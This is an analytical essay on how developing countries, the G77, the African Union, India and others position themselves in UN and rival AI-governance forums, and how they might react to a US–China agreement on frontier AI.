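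The two texts are similar despite the rivalry between their sponsors. Both begin by resolving to bridge "the artificial intelligence and other digital divides". The American text asks states to help developing countries obtain data and computing resources, build expertise and take part in developing AI systems as well as using them. China's adds joint research laboratories and training centres. But both provide for technology transfer, the handing over of know-how, software or equipment, only on terms the owner accepts, so the owner can refuse or set the price.

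China's text goes further in its preamble, where the Assembly states that members "should enjoy equal opportunities" in designing, developing and using AI. This is the closest either resolution comes to arguing against lock-in, in which a rule keeps today's leaders ahead for as long as it lasts. A treaty that froze every country's AI development at its current level would deny most of them an equal opportunity to develop frontier AI. Another line states that actions contrary to international law could hinder AI development. It names no country, though China has long described American technology restrictions in such terms. Both texts also favour a "non-discriminatory business environment", but the American one uses the phrase in a paragraph about the private sector, while China's addresses it to the whole international community.

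Excluding military AI probably made both texts easier to adopt. It also means that nothing the Assembly has set up under these resolutions covers the only substantive understanding reported from Shenzhen, which concerns human involvement in military decisions. A developing country that wanted a say in that understanding would have to raise it elsewhere, such as in the Assembly's separate work on military AI, which included a resolution in December 2024.

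### A panel of forty and a two-day meeting

In September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. In it, members agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on how to govern it. Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington notes that the idea for the panel came from the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. Members negotiated the details in New York for several months, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The Assembly adopted the result on 26 August 2025, again without a vote, as resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

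The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them and the General Assembly appoints them. Each year they summarize existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in a report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel could therefore report how dangerous a class of models appears to be, but not tell governments to ban it. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing country. No more than two members may share a nationality, so Americans and Chinese together can hold at most four seats.

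The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of up to two days that alternates between Geneva and New York. Governments and other participants exchange views, and two co-chairs write a summary. The General Assembly gave it seven subjects, including safe systems, human rights, gaps in computing capacity and open AI models. Limits on frontier AI are not among them, although a determined delegation could raise them under "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems.

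Neither body has its own budget. UN staff support them "within existing resources", and delegates from poorer countries depend on donations for travel. The Assembly may decide whether to continue them when it reviews the Compact in the session that opens in September 2027.

After the adoption, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the G77, said that the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but that nobody should mistake this for a compromise on its core priorities, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. He named those priorities as capacity-building and a meaningful part in AI processes. Developing countries secured a part in the process, with a guaranteed co-chair in each body, but on capacity-building they got a subject for discussion and a hope that UN agencies would take the results into account.

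### The United States votes no

Six months later the Assembly had to appoint the Panel's members, and this time the United States asked for a recorded vote. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine said it objected to the expert Russia had nominated. American allies in Europe and Asia voted yes alongside Russia, China and many developing countries, as the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reported.

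The margin slightly overstates support for the resolution, because another 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. Countries can be absent for many reasons, from quiet sympathy with Washington to a small mission having no one available to attend.

The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the organisation to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine "economic and strategic competition" in this century. The Panel cannot regulate anything, but her point about competition better explains the objection. A government that expects AI to determine which countries lead has little reason to let an assembly where it has one of 193 votes set the rules.

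The United States had taken a very different position two years earlier. In March 2024, under Joe Biden, its representative introduced a text that says the UN system has a unique role in "reaching global consensus" on trustworthy AI. She told the Assembly that the world must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. After Donald Trump returned to office, his government still let resolution 79/325 pass in August 2025. It could easily have objected, as it did that same morning to a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, when it forced a vote and cast the only vote against. Either the American position on AI hardened over the winter, or the government had not thought a panel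 that had no members yet was worth opposing.

Developing countries hold a large majority in the Global Dialogue, but the United States, one of the two likely drafters of the rules, rejects the forum. The vote in February suggests that if the United States negotiated limits with China, it would not do so there.

### The demands of the Group of 77

Uruguay, which spoke for the G77 during 2026, expressed the group's regret at the American request for a vote. The G77 set out its own demands in statements around the Global Dialogue. More than 130 governments have to agree on these statements, so they tend to be general and repetitive, and the changes from one to the next are often more informative than the text they share.

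The Group of 77 (2026) told the first Dialogue in Geneva in July that AI is "first and foremost, a development issue". The group said it would measure the Dialogue by whether more developing countries gained knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships, and did not mention whether AI became less dangerous.

The Group of 77 also wants more than access to finished products. In May it said that developing countries "must not remain mere consumers" of AI, and asked for better access to data, computing power and foundational models (Group of 77, 2026). By July it was predicting that the next divide would concern "the capacity to shape technology". If the United States and China offered other states cheap use of their models in return for accepting a cap on training, they would meet only part of this demand, and the cap might make the rest harder to meet.

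Developing countries have brought up funding every time. At the Dialogue's launch in September 2025, the Group of 77 (2025) asked for "affordable and sustainable financing". In April 2026, the Group of 77 (2026) complained that the plans for Geneva left out a proposed Global Fund on AI. In May, it asked for resources that were "adequate, predictable and accessible". But at the Geneva meeting, the group spoke of "innovative voluntary financing options" and did not name the fund. Voluntary financing is unpredictable because donors can stop paying. The softer wording may only reflect what the group thought it could get in a forum without a budget.

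The group has moved the other way on technology transfer. The resolutions of 2024 leave the terms to mutual agreement, whereas in May the group called for transfer "on fair and equitable terms". In a treaty, the older wording would allow a company to ask an impossible price, while the newer wording would let the buyer at least argue that the price was unfair. The group also wants states to examine measures that restrict the flow of technology, and in April it asked the Dialogue to consider the effects of "unilateral coercive measures", the UN's usual term for sanctions that states impose without the Security Council.

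In May and July the G77 also asked for respect for policy space, meaning a government's freedom to choose rules that suit its own circumstances. This demand complicates any treaty on frontier AI, even a fair one, because a limit that applies everywhere takes away some of that freedom. A government could cite the G77's statements against a limit it had helped to negotiate. Yet the group also argued in May that "voluntary approaches alone are insufficient to address systemic risks". The two positions are compatible if binding rules fall mainly on the countries and companies that build the most powerful systems and leave everyone else more freedom. The group has not explicitly proposed this arrangement, which would be the reverse of the NPT, where the heavier duties fall on countries without nuclear weapons.

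The statements contain little about safety. The July statement has one short paragraph on it, which endorses transparency, human oversight and safeguards against bias, and asks for "concrete support" so that all countries can put such principles into practice. None of the statements covers thresholds, limits on training compute, inspections or the loss of human control over AI, which would probably make up nearly all of a US–China draft. The group is therefore uncommitted on the substance of such a draft, and better prepared to argue about what it should get in return for accepting it than about where a threshold should lie.

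The G77 said in Geneva that the United Nations "remains the most legitimate and inclusive forum". In May it had called any approach that sidelines multilateral processes, or excludes most of the world's people, "neither sustainable nor acceptable". That statement, made about a week before Trump and Xi met in Beijing, is the closest the G77 has come to rejecting joint control by two powers.

### What it means to speak jointly with China

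The sentence was more likely a warning about clubs of rich countries and the United States' turn against the UN process. It was almost certainly not about that meeting, because the group delivered it on behalf of "the Group of 77 and China".

The Group of 77's association with China affects how the group describes inequality in AI. In January the Group of 77 (2026) asked for technology transfer "in particular from developed to developing countries". China counts itself as a developing country, so the request is aimed at the United States, Europe and Japan. In May the group complained that a few countries and corporations, "mainly from the North", control data, computing power and technology. Neither phrase obviously refers to Chinese companies, although they build many of the world's most capable models. The group issues its statements with China and is unlikely to criticise Beijing, so its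 silence does not show whether its members are content with Chinese power over AI. Some may dislike it but say so only in private or in their own national statements.

China has repeatedly endorsed the G77's view of the UN's role. When it introduced its resolution in 2024, its representative stressed that developing countries were not getting the full benefits of AI, according to JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024). At the Geneva Dialogue, its ambassador, Jia Guide, called for the UN to be the "main channel" and said that countries had a right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026).

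If China then wrote limits with the United States alone, any G77 member could quote this back. China could respond by sending the finished text to the General Assembly for endorsement, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the NPT in 1968. That would involve the UN, and a majority might well approve the text. But in May the G77 asked for a part in "all aspects" of AI governance, including setting standards, and a yes-or-no vote on a finished text would not provide that.

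### Africa's own documents

The African Union is franker than the G77 about why its members have so little influence. Its *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) notes that forums on AI meet mostly in rich countries and that Africa has had a limited presence in them. According to the strategy, travel is expensive, officials often do not hear about the meetings, and many lack the technical background to follow them. It also blames the brain drain, since African experts are at the centre of these discussions but have left the continent.

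The strategy would have the African Union Commission coordinate the continent's positions, train diplomats, hold workshops before big meetings, and use the Union's seat in the G20. Its list of subjects is wider than the G77's. It calls for African participation in debates on the "planetary and existential risks of AI" and in discussions of AI in modern warfare, a subject that resolutions 78/265, 78/311 and 79/325 all exclude. That would give African governments some basis for claiming a role in the matters that Trump and Xi have discussed.

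The strategy's emphasis on funding differs from the G77's. It says AI development in Africa "should primarily rely on" African governments and companies, so that the resulting capabilities are sovereign. It acknowledges that financing from African private companies "remains insignificant" and plans to seek international and philanthropic funds as well. Ministers adopted the strategy in Accra in July 2024, when six African countries had a stand-alone AI strategy. It runs for five years from 2025, starting with governance frameworks and fundraising, and the core projects begin only in 2028. If a treaty froze capabilities at their level on some date before 2028, that date would fall before much of this programme had begun.

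The Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, from a summit in Kigali in April 2025, commits its signatories to computing infrastructure under African control, a $60 billion Africa AI Fund and an Africa AI Council, according to CIL's *Artificial Intelligence & Technology In International Law News Update* (2025). One of its aims, as reproduced in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is to foster the responsible design and development of AI in Africa, as well as its use.

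The declaration is not strictly an African Union document, since a Rwandan technology centre and Rwanda's ministry for digital affairs hosted the summit with the World Economic Forum, according to C4IR Rwanda's *Global AI Summit on Africa 2025* (2025). Accounts of who signed differ. The Star's *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI declaration at global summit* (2025) counts 54 signatories, including the African Union itself, while Matata, in *Africa's journey toward ethical AI adoption*, reports that all 55 of the Union's member states endorsed it. Either count means very broad support, though a declaration is easy to sign. The declaration is about African control over computing, but The Star reports that its launch had support from the Gates Foundation, which is American.

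### The South Centre's sharper wording

The South Centre objected to exclusion more bluntly than the G77 did. In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), it told the meeting in Geneva that the governance of AI "cannot be decided by a handful of large economies alone" and that talks are legitimate only if the Global South has "an equal voice". Unlike "mainly from the North", the phrase "large economies" describes China as well as the United States, even though China is a member of the South Centre.

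Some of the Centre's seven requests would also be harder for a US–China draft to satisfy. The Centre wants states to make AI technology transfer mandatory, whereas the G77 asks for fair terms. It wants states to promote open-source AI, partly so that countries don't depend on a single supplier, and restrictions on open-weight models would conflict with that. It prefers compatible rules to identical ones. It also asks that developing countries have a substantive part in setting safety approaches and evaluation frameworks. American and Chinese officials would be settling the same questions if they compared their testing methods, as Bessent proposed.

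A year earlier, in July 2025, the main worry in *The AI Race* was fragmentation. Uribe Terán (2025) wrote this research paper for the Centre, but it gives his own views. He contrasted a deregulating United States with a European Union that was regulating by risk, and feared that developing countries without the necessary infrastructure or technical capacity would end up on the margins of both systems. A common rulebook would solve that problem but not the one the Centre raised in 2026, which an agreement between two large economies could make worse.

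### Who takes part

In September 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI reported that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were party to none of seven AI initiatives from outside the UN. The seven included the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the declaration from the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. Only seven countries were party to all of the initiatives: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

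The second figure partly reflects which initiatives were counted. One was a statement by ministers of the G7, which consists of those seven countries, so no other country could have signed all the initiatives. The count of 118 is more reliable, but it measures signatures rather than influence. China, for example, had not signed several of the seven initiatives but had far more influence on AI than most countries that had signed them all.

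Participation looks much higher in the UN's own forum. Delegations from 163 countries, with more than 60 ministers, came to Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. This shows that most governments will attend when invited, but it doesn't update the earlier count, because attending a meeting that takes no decisions is easier than joining an agreement.

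Many developing countries still find it hard to attend the talks. In April the G77 asked the organisers not to hold sessions at the same time, because many of its delegations are small. It also asked about travel support and interpreters. A country that cannot attend two sessions at once will struggle to check whether a proposed threshold suits it, even with a formal seat in the negotiation. The South Centre made a related request for help in building institutions that can "test, evaluate and verify" AI systems.

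The second Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027. Under resolution 79/325, its co-chairs must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. These understandings will be the first outcome of the Dialogue that governments negotiate themselves, since the co-chairs alone write the annual summary. The negotiations would be a natural place for developing countries to say how they think a frontier threshold or a reportable AI incident should be defined. American and Chinese officials could have working definitions of both by then.

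## Where India and other developing countries stand

Developing countries issue joint statements on AI through the G77, but in 2026 they also joined rival projects. Some joined an American supply-chain grouping, and others an organisation founded by China. A few called for tighter control of frontier AI than either the United States or China has offered. India is the largest country outside the US–China talks. It once refused a treaty that two powers had drafted, so other governments would probably watch closely how it responded to a joint US–China text on AI.

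### What India has said for itself

On 19 June 2026 the co-chairs of the UN's Scientific Panel on AI, the journalist Maria Ressa and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, met member states in the General Assembly. In *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*, India's ambassador, Parvathaneni (2026), asked the Panel to keep strictly to its mandate, give AI's benefits as much attention as its risks, and avoid "policy prescription". He also aligned India with the joint statement of the G77 and China.

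India asked that the Panel not issue prescriptions, which its mandate already rules out. This request suggests that India worries about a UN body recommending limits as well as about the United States and China imposing them. In the same speech, Parvathaneni also called for developing countries to be "active participants in shaping the future of AI governance". These two positions are consistent if India expects scientists to supply evidence and governments to write the rules. India would then need its own experts to judge a proposed threshold, because the Panel would not do so.

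Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior minister for external affairs, led the Indian delegation to the Global Dialogue in Geneva three weeks later. He named human oversight, human rights and the prevention of misuse as the foundations of AI governance, according to The Tribune's *AI governance must preserve human oversight, uphold human rights, prevent misuse*. But he said that for the Global South to take part meaningfully, "we must first close the glaring capacity gaps". Taken literally, putting capacity first would delay any binding limit for years. He also called the United Nations the right platform for consensus and the Dialogue "a deciding forum", although it makes no decisions.

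India offers to close some of those gaps itself. *Briefing on "Towards a Network for Inclusive AI Capacity Development"* (Parvathaneni, December 2025) described a planned UN-supported network of training centres. The Indian Institute of Technology Madras, which has a campus in Zanzibar, had offered to join and had hosted the first workshop. An older Indian programme has trained nearly 200,000 officials, mostly from the Global South. These offers are modest compared with China's, but they give India a claim to lead developing countries on AI that does not depend on having a frontier model.

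### The declaration that both powers signed

India's largest diplomatic effort on AI was the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Britain, South Korea and France had hosted earlier summits in the series. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development as endorsers of the summit's declaration. The list includes both the United States and China, as well as Russia, Iran, Israel, Brazil, Kenya and the UAE, but not South Africa, Nigeria or Pakistan.

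Washington had refused to sign the declaration of the previous summit, in Paris, so its signature was an achievement for the hosts. They got it with a text that imposes no obligations and uses the word "voluntary" ten times. The signatories "take note of" a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is meant to widen access to basic AI resources, and describe it as non-binding. On safety, they recognize the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable policy. The declaration sets no capability thresholds and does not require anyone to test a model or report an incident.

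A columnist with Brazil's interests in mind objected in CircleID's *AI* that the declaration did not mention technology transfer, compulsory licensing or even developing countries. The columnist also faulted it for spreading responsibility among states, companies and others, which in practice favours whoever has the most money. The declaration never names the United Nations, which Kirti Vardhan Singh praised five months later as the proper platform. India may have dropped mention of the UN to win the American signature, but this is a guess.

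The declaration helps predict India's reaction to a US–China draft mainly by showing what India was content to host. India has repeatedly asked for access and for a role in making the rules, and it has avoided binding commitments. The Daily Jagran (2026) likewise reports that India prefers flexible governance, adapted to local needs, to strict and uniform international rules. A joint cap on training would be strict and uniform, so India might resist it even if the United States and China had invited Indian negotiators from the start.

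The summit also brought India promises of money. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) put the boost at $200 billion, while India's IT minister claimed more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments alone, according to NewsX (2026). Money pledged at summits tends to arrive late and incomplete. Even so, a government that expects American companies to build on that scale has a reason to avoid quarrels with Washington.

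### Inside Pax Silica, outside the rest

On 20 February 2026, the day after the date on the declaration, India joined Pax Silica, a US-led grouping on the security of AI and semiconductor supply chains. When the grouping began in December 2025, NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* noted that India and Brazil were missing. At the signing in New Delhi, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said that its members were saying no to "weaponised dependency", according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*. He presumably meant dependence on China, but an Indian company that relies on American chips and models could apply the phrase to the United States.

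Pax Silica grew quickly. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reported that 35 countries signed a declaration on AI opportunity at its June summit. Deccan Chronicle's *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026) listed India among them. Argentina, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and the Philippines are also members, but no African country has joined. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean records complaints that the grouping is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, though he still thinks it is the best-placed grouping of its kind.

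In November, India, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE were among ten countries that signed the San Francisco Declaration, according to The Free Press Journal's *India Enters 10-Nation AI Security Alliance Led By US* (2026). The signatories aim to prevent the theft, unauthorised transfer and hostile acquisition of sensitive technology, including specialised software and know-how. They will also draw up a joint list of technologies and supply chains that need protection from Chinese influence, according to Mint's *India joins US-led pact to safeguard AI supply chains from China*.

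After decades of complaining about controls on nuclear exports, India will now help decide which AI technologies to guard. Jaswant Singh once described a choice between abolishing a privileged class and joining it, and on AI supply chains India has joined. Its complaint about a "G2" can still be honest, but joining suggests that New Delhi might object much less to a US–China draft if the drafters offered India a place among the privileged.

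Membership in Pax Silica has not yet brought India into the talks on frontier AI. India had been a member for seven months when Trump and Xi set up their dialogue without it in September. India also did not join the available alternatives. It stayed out of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in Shanghai in July, because of what The Tribune called "enduring mutual distrust". According to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), India, Britain, France and Japan were not among the first signatories of the September "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models".

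India's absence from the call's signatories weakens its case. India's main grievance was exclusion, and the call proposes a UN institution in which it would have a seat. The signatories also explicitly ask that stricter oversight not widen the gap between countries. India therefore had good reason to sign. The Tribune's columnist infers that it preferred to keep its options open. The statement remains open for signature.

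### The lesson of 1955

India also stood between two technological powers during the Cold War. In *Bhabha, Cold War, nuclear technology, 1955*, a column The Indian Express published during the February summit, the foreign-policy analyst C. Raja Mohan recalled that Homi Bhabha presided over the first UN conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, in Geneva, and argued there that atomic energy could let poor countries leap into modernity. Bhabha kept close ties with Western scientists, and the United States, Canada, Britain and France all helped India start its nuclear programme. In Raja Mohan's view, Bhabha understood that only countries with their own capacity can shape international rules.

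Raja Mohan treats India's nuclear history partly as a warning. After Bhabha and Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru died in the mid-1960s, India misread the politics of nuclear technology and was isolated by the mid-1970s. Its programme stagnated, while China and South Korea, which started on civilian reactors much later, came to dominate reactor exports to the Global South. He therefore wants India to build AI capacity at home, deepen its partnership with the United States while remaining open to others, and speak about governance from experience rather than with "mushy rhetoric".

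He blames the isolation on a misreading but leaves out India's dispute with its suppliers over its 1974 nuclear test. General-purpose AI makes such disputes more likely because the same chips can train a model for hospitals or for the army.

The advice to build capacity first is sound but expensive. The IndiaAI Mission, the government's main programme, has a budget of 10,372 crore rupees, roughly $1.2 billion, according to The Daily Jagran. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 alone, more than 200 times as much. When Bhabha went to Geneva, a government could hope to join the leading group in nuclear technology with one laboratory and a few reactors.

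### WAICO's founders

China's organisation attracted a different set of countries. On 16 July 2026, 29 states, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, signed the agreement establishing WAICO, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), published on the Chinese government's website. The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. It is supposed to promote cooperation on AI, keep the technology "beneficial, safe and fair", and work by "extensive consultation", but these announced aims do not include a limit on frontier AI.

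TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) also lists Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, and counts 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Several of these governments are under American sanctions or on bad terms with Washington, so their decision to join is little evidence of their views on AI. Brazil's and Indonesia's decisions are stronger evidence, because both are large democracies that trade heavily with the West and both had endorsed India's declaration in February.

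Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry notice reproduced by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, records that Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while the other six sent diplomats already posted in Beijing. Signing required little of them. Most probably joined in the hope of training, equipment or goodwill, which they could accept without endorsing whatever China later agreed with the United States.

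Still, if the United States and China finished a joint text, China could use WAICO, which has at least 37 member states and a secretariat in Shanghai, to invite those states to accede. The members could also point out that they had been promised consultation, and ask why China had consulted Washington first.

### Developing countries that asked for controls

The September call is the best evidence that some developing countries want limits on frontier AI as well as a share in it. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists among its first signatories Presidents William Ruto of Kenya, Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa and Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan, and the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the UAE. Singapore's prime minister also signed, although Singapore counts as a developing country only because it belongs to the G77.

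They asked companies to accept "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also asked governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". These proposals are much more specific about danger than anything the G77 has said. The proposal on incident reports is also the opposite of the arrangement Trump and Xi made the same week, in which only two governments would hear of an incident.

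The signatories also called for countries in all regions to have access to scientific capacity, expertise and "trusted evaluation", a demand that poorer countries could see as their own. If Kenya could have an advanced model tested by people it trusted, it would not need to accept an American or Chinese threshold without checking it. The call contains no funding for this. It is also non-binding and leaves governments to negotiate the thresholds later, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Nick Moes, who heads an AI governance non-profit, welcomed the breadth of support but said that governments would have to commit money and diplomatic effort, according to Radio Generation's *Kenya joins 20 nations in demanding stronger AI safeguards* (2026).

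The call has limited support in the Global South. Eleven of its 20 countries are European, and the leaders of Finland and Norway initiated it. Only two of Africa's 54 states, Kenya and South Africa, signed at first, and no state in Latin America or South Asia did. Kenya and South Africa's support for a text launched by two rich countries shows that they do not reject every rule proposed elsewhere. They seem to care what the rule contains and whether they would help run it.

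Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave a practical reason for signing. He wrote that AI's risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation (*Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, The Straits Times). The same reasoning could lead a small state to accept a good US–China text. A country that cannot protect itself from a dangerous model benefits from a limit on that model, whoever wrote the limit, much as Zambia benefited from its neighbours' promises under the NPT.

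### Governments that want investment from both

Another group of governments mostly uses AI policy to attract capital and chips without choosing a side. Kazakhstan has taken this approach furthest. In 2026 it endorsed India's declaration, joined Pax Silica, became a founding member of WAICO and signed the September call. None of these commits it to much, and together they help it maintain relations with all sides.

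The Gulf states can invest money as well as attract it. The UAE signed the September call and the San Francisco Declaration. It has also become an exporter of AI infrastructure, according to *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026). Its state-owned technology group G42 agreed in February to build a supercomputer in India with Emirati capital and chips from the American company Cerebras. Indian law will govern the machine, and the data will stay in India. Joshi concludes that most countries cannot realistically be fully independent but can spread their dependence over several partners.

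G42 had already found that this spreading has limits. In 2023 and 2024, under American pressure, it cut its ties with Chinese hardware suppliers and sold its stakes in Chinese companies, before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. The UAE still trades with China on a large scale, but at the most advanced level of AI it had to choose between the United States and China. Trump's announcement in November that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad was therefore bad news for Abu Dhabi, which had already given up the Chinese alternative to get access to American technology.

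South-East Asia is divided. Singapore and the Philippines belong to Pax Silica, while Indonesia, Laos, Brunei and Vietnam have signed the WAICO agreement. Membership is a poor guide to the technology a country uses, since Singapore also builds on Chinese open-weight models. An Asian diplomat quoted by TNW said that China had "been making inroads" in the region by helping countries build up their AI capacity. The diplomat added that China "portrays itself" as speaking for developing countries.

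Gulf and South-East Asian governments have the most to lose if the United States and China stop competing. As long as the two are rivals, Vietnam, for example, can hint to each that it might turn to the other. A joint text that set common conditions for selling chips or releasing models would end this leverage by leaving these governments with, in effect, one seller instead of two. They might object for that reason even if they cared little about equality among nations.

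### A Chinese classification of the Global South

*The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) gives a more systematic account of these differences. It sorts countries by capability (chips, research, capital, skills and institutions) and by what their governments want from AI policy. Cai and Guan are scholars at Fudan University, a state university in Shanghai. Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, which also reposts official news about WAICO, published the paper in July 2026.

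| Type | Examples | Main aim | What it might want from a US–China draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda, Ghana, Senegal | AI for farming, health, schools and public services | Money, tools and cheap access |
| Rule-balancing | Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia | Flexible rules, coordinated within a region | Room to adapt the rules |
| Sovereignty-shaping | India, Brazil, UAE, Saudi Arabia, sometimes South Africa | Their own computing power and a hand in writing rules | Permission to keep building, and a seat |
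| External-embedding | Pacific islands, Caribbean states | Ready-made rules from the EU, UNESCO or a regional body | Help with compliance |

The first three columns follow Cai and Guan, and the last is an inference from them. The classification predicts what a country would ask for better than which side it would take. India, Brazil and the UAE are all in one class, yet India and the UAE joined Pax Silica while Brazil helped to found WAICO. Singapore and Indonesia are also classed together, but Singapore joined Pax Silica and Indonesia helped to found WAICO. A state's capability seems to determine how much it can ask for in return for its consent, while its security worries and trade determine which side it deals with.

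Cai and Guan do not expect the Global South to become a "third pole" beside the United States and China any time soon, because its members need different things. They expect loose coalitions on single issues, such as affordable computing power or open models. If they are right, the United States and China could win support one group at a time, for example by offering Kenya cheap access and India a seat. But if the two countries restricted open models, they would go against one of the few positions that very different developing countries share.

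They argue that inclusive governance depends more on countries' ability to test models, regulate purchases and obtain computing power than on representation. The point about ability is fair, but the conclusion deserves some suspicion because it also suits China, which can supply equipment and training more easily than it can share control.

### China on both sides of the table

Cai and Guan leave China out of their four types and group it with the United States and the European Union as a technologically advanced actor. They have no "high capability" class because hardly any country in the Global South comes near American or Chinese levels. This grouping is sensible as a measure of AI capability, but it is awkward for the Chinese government, which calls China a developing country.

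China presents itself as leading on behalf of other countries. A month before the WAICO signing, state television described the organization as a response to "the call of the Global South" (CGTN, 2026). In July Xi warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices" and said that its development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran. At the New Delhi summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, he proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the group. TNW reports that Chinese diplomats at the UN described their country's cheap open models as a public good.

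A hospital in Dar es Salaam can download a Chinese open-weight model today and keep using it even if Beijing changes its policy next year. American developers have mostly kept their best models on their own servers, and Fortune (2026) reported that US export controls took two of them offline for weeks in the summer of 2026. Chinese developers publish their models to gain customers and influence, but users still benefit.

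China would put much of this at risk by drafting limits with Washington. If the text restricted open-weight releases, China would withdraw the most useful thing it has given developing countries. It would also go back on what it has told them at the UN about equal opportunities and the UN's central role. Although neither country would be writing the rules alone, other governments would notice how few had taken part.

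In 1968 the Chinese state press attacked the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a fraud that the United States and the Soviet Union had devised to protect their monopoly. Indian diplomats know this record well and would readily quote it, which would add to China's embarrassment.

Writing AI rules with the United States would probably damage China's standing among developing countries less than its critics hope, at least at first. Many WAICO members depend on Chinese loans, trade or equipment and would complain only in private, if at all. The G77 would find it difficult to condemn a Chinese text. The Soviet Union co-wrote the NPT and kept most of its friends in the developing world. China would lose standing more slowly, as India or Brazil replaced it as spokesman for developing countries and governments gave less weight to its next appeal to equality. Beijing might accept that loss in exchange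 for American recognition as an equal, especially if the agreement also loosened controls on chips.

China could reduce the burden on poorer countries by insisting on terms they want, such as an exemption for smaller open models or a fund for training. Its double position would then give them something like an advocate in the negotiations. Whether it would use its bargaining power this way is uncertain. In September, according to The Tribune, Xi spoke of the capability and responsibility of "both countries" to keep AI under human control, without mentioning any others.

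### Whose refusal would matter

A state that refuses to join an agreement can weaken it in two ways. It can leave a gap in enforcement, for example by hosting a training run that members have banned, or it can make the agreement look like a private arrangement between two powers. Most developing countries could do only the second, because they have very little of the world's advanced computing. Cai and Guan cite a directory that lists about 4,438 data centres in the United States and some 260 in all of Africa.

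These data-centre counts are a crude measure of AI capacity, because a building full of e-mail servers counts as much as one that can train a leading model. The same directory lists only 369 data centres in China, fewer than in Germany or Britain, although China is second in frontier AI. Enforcement depends on how many advanced chips a country has in one place, who can cut off the supply of new ones, and whether anyone there knows how to use them.

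| State | What it contributes | Main effect of its refusal |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Capital, electricity, and a campus in Abu Dhabi planned in 2025 for up to five gigawatts | A gap in enforcement while its imported chips remain useful |
| India | A target of training about 10 million people a year in AI skills, and investment pledges of $200 billion or more | A loss of legitimacy now, and a growing gap later |
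| Malaysia | About 13 per cent of the world's chip packaging and testing, and many new data centres | Disruption of the chip supply, and some gap in enforcement |
| Chile | Roughly a quarter of the world's mined copper | Mainly a loss of legitimacy |
| Brazil and Indonesia | Large markets, and founding membership of WAICO | Mainly a loss of legitimacy, especially for China |
| Kenya and South Africa | Support from developing countries that want controls | A loss of legitimacy |

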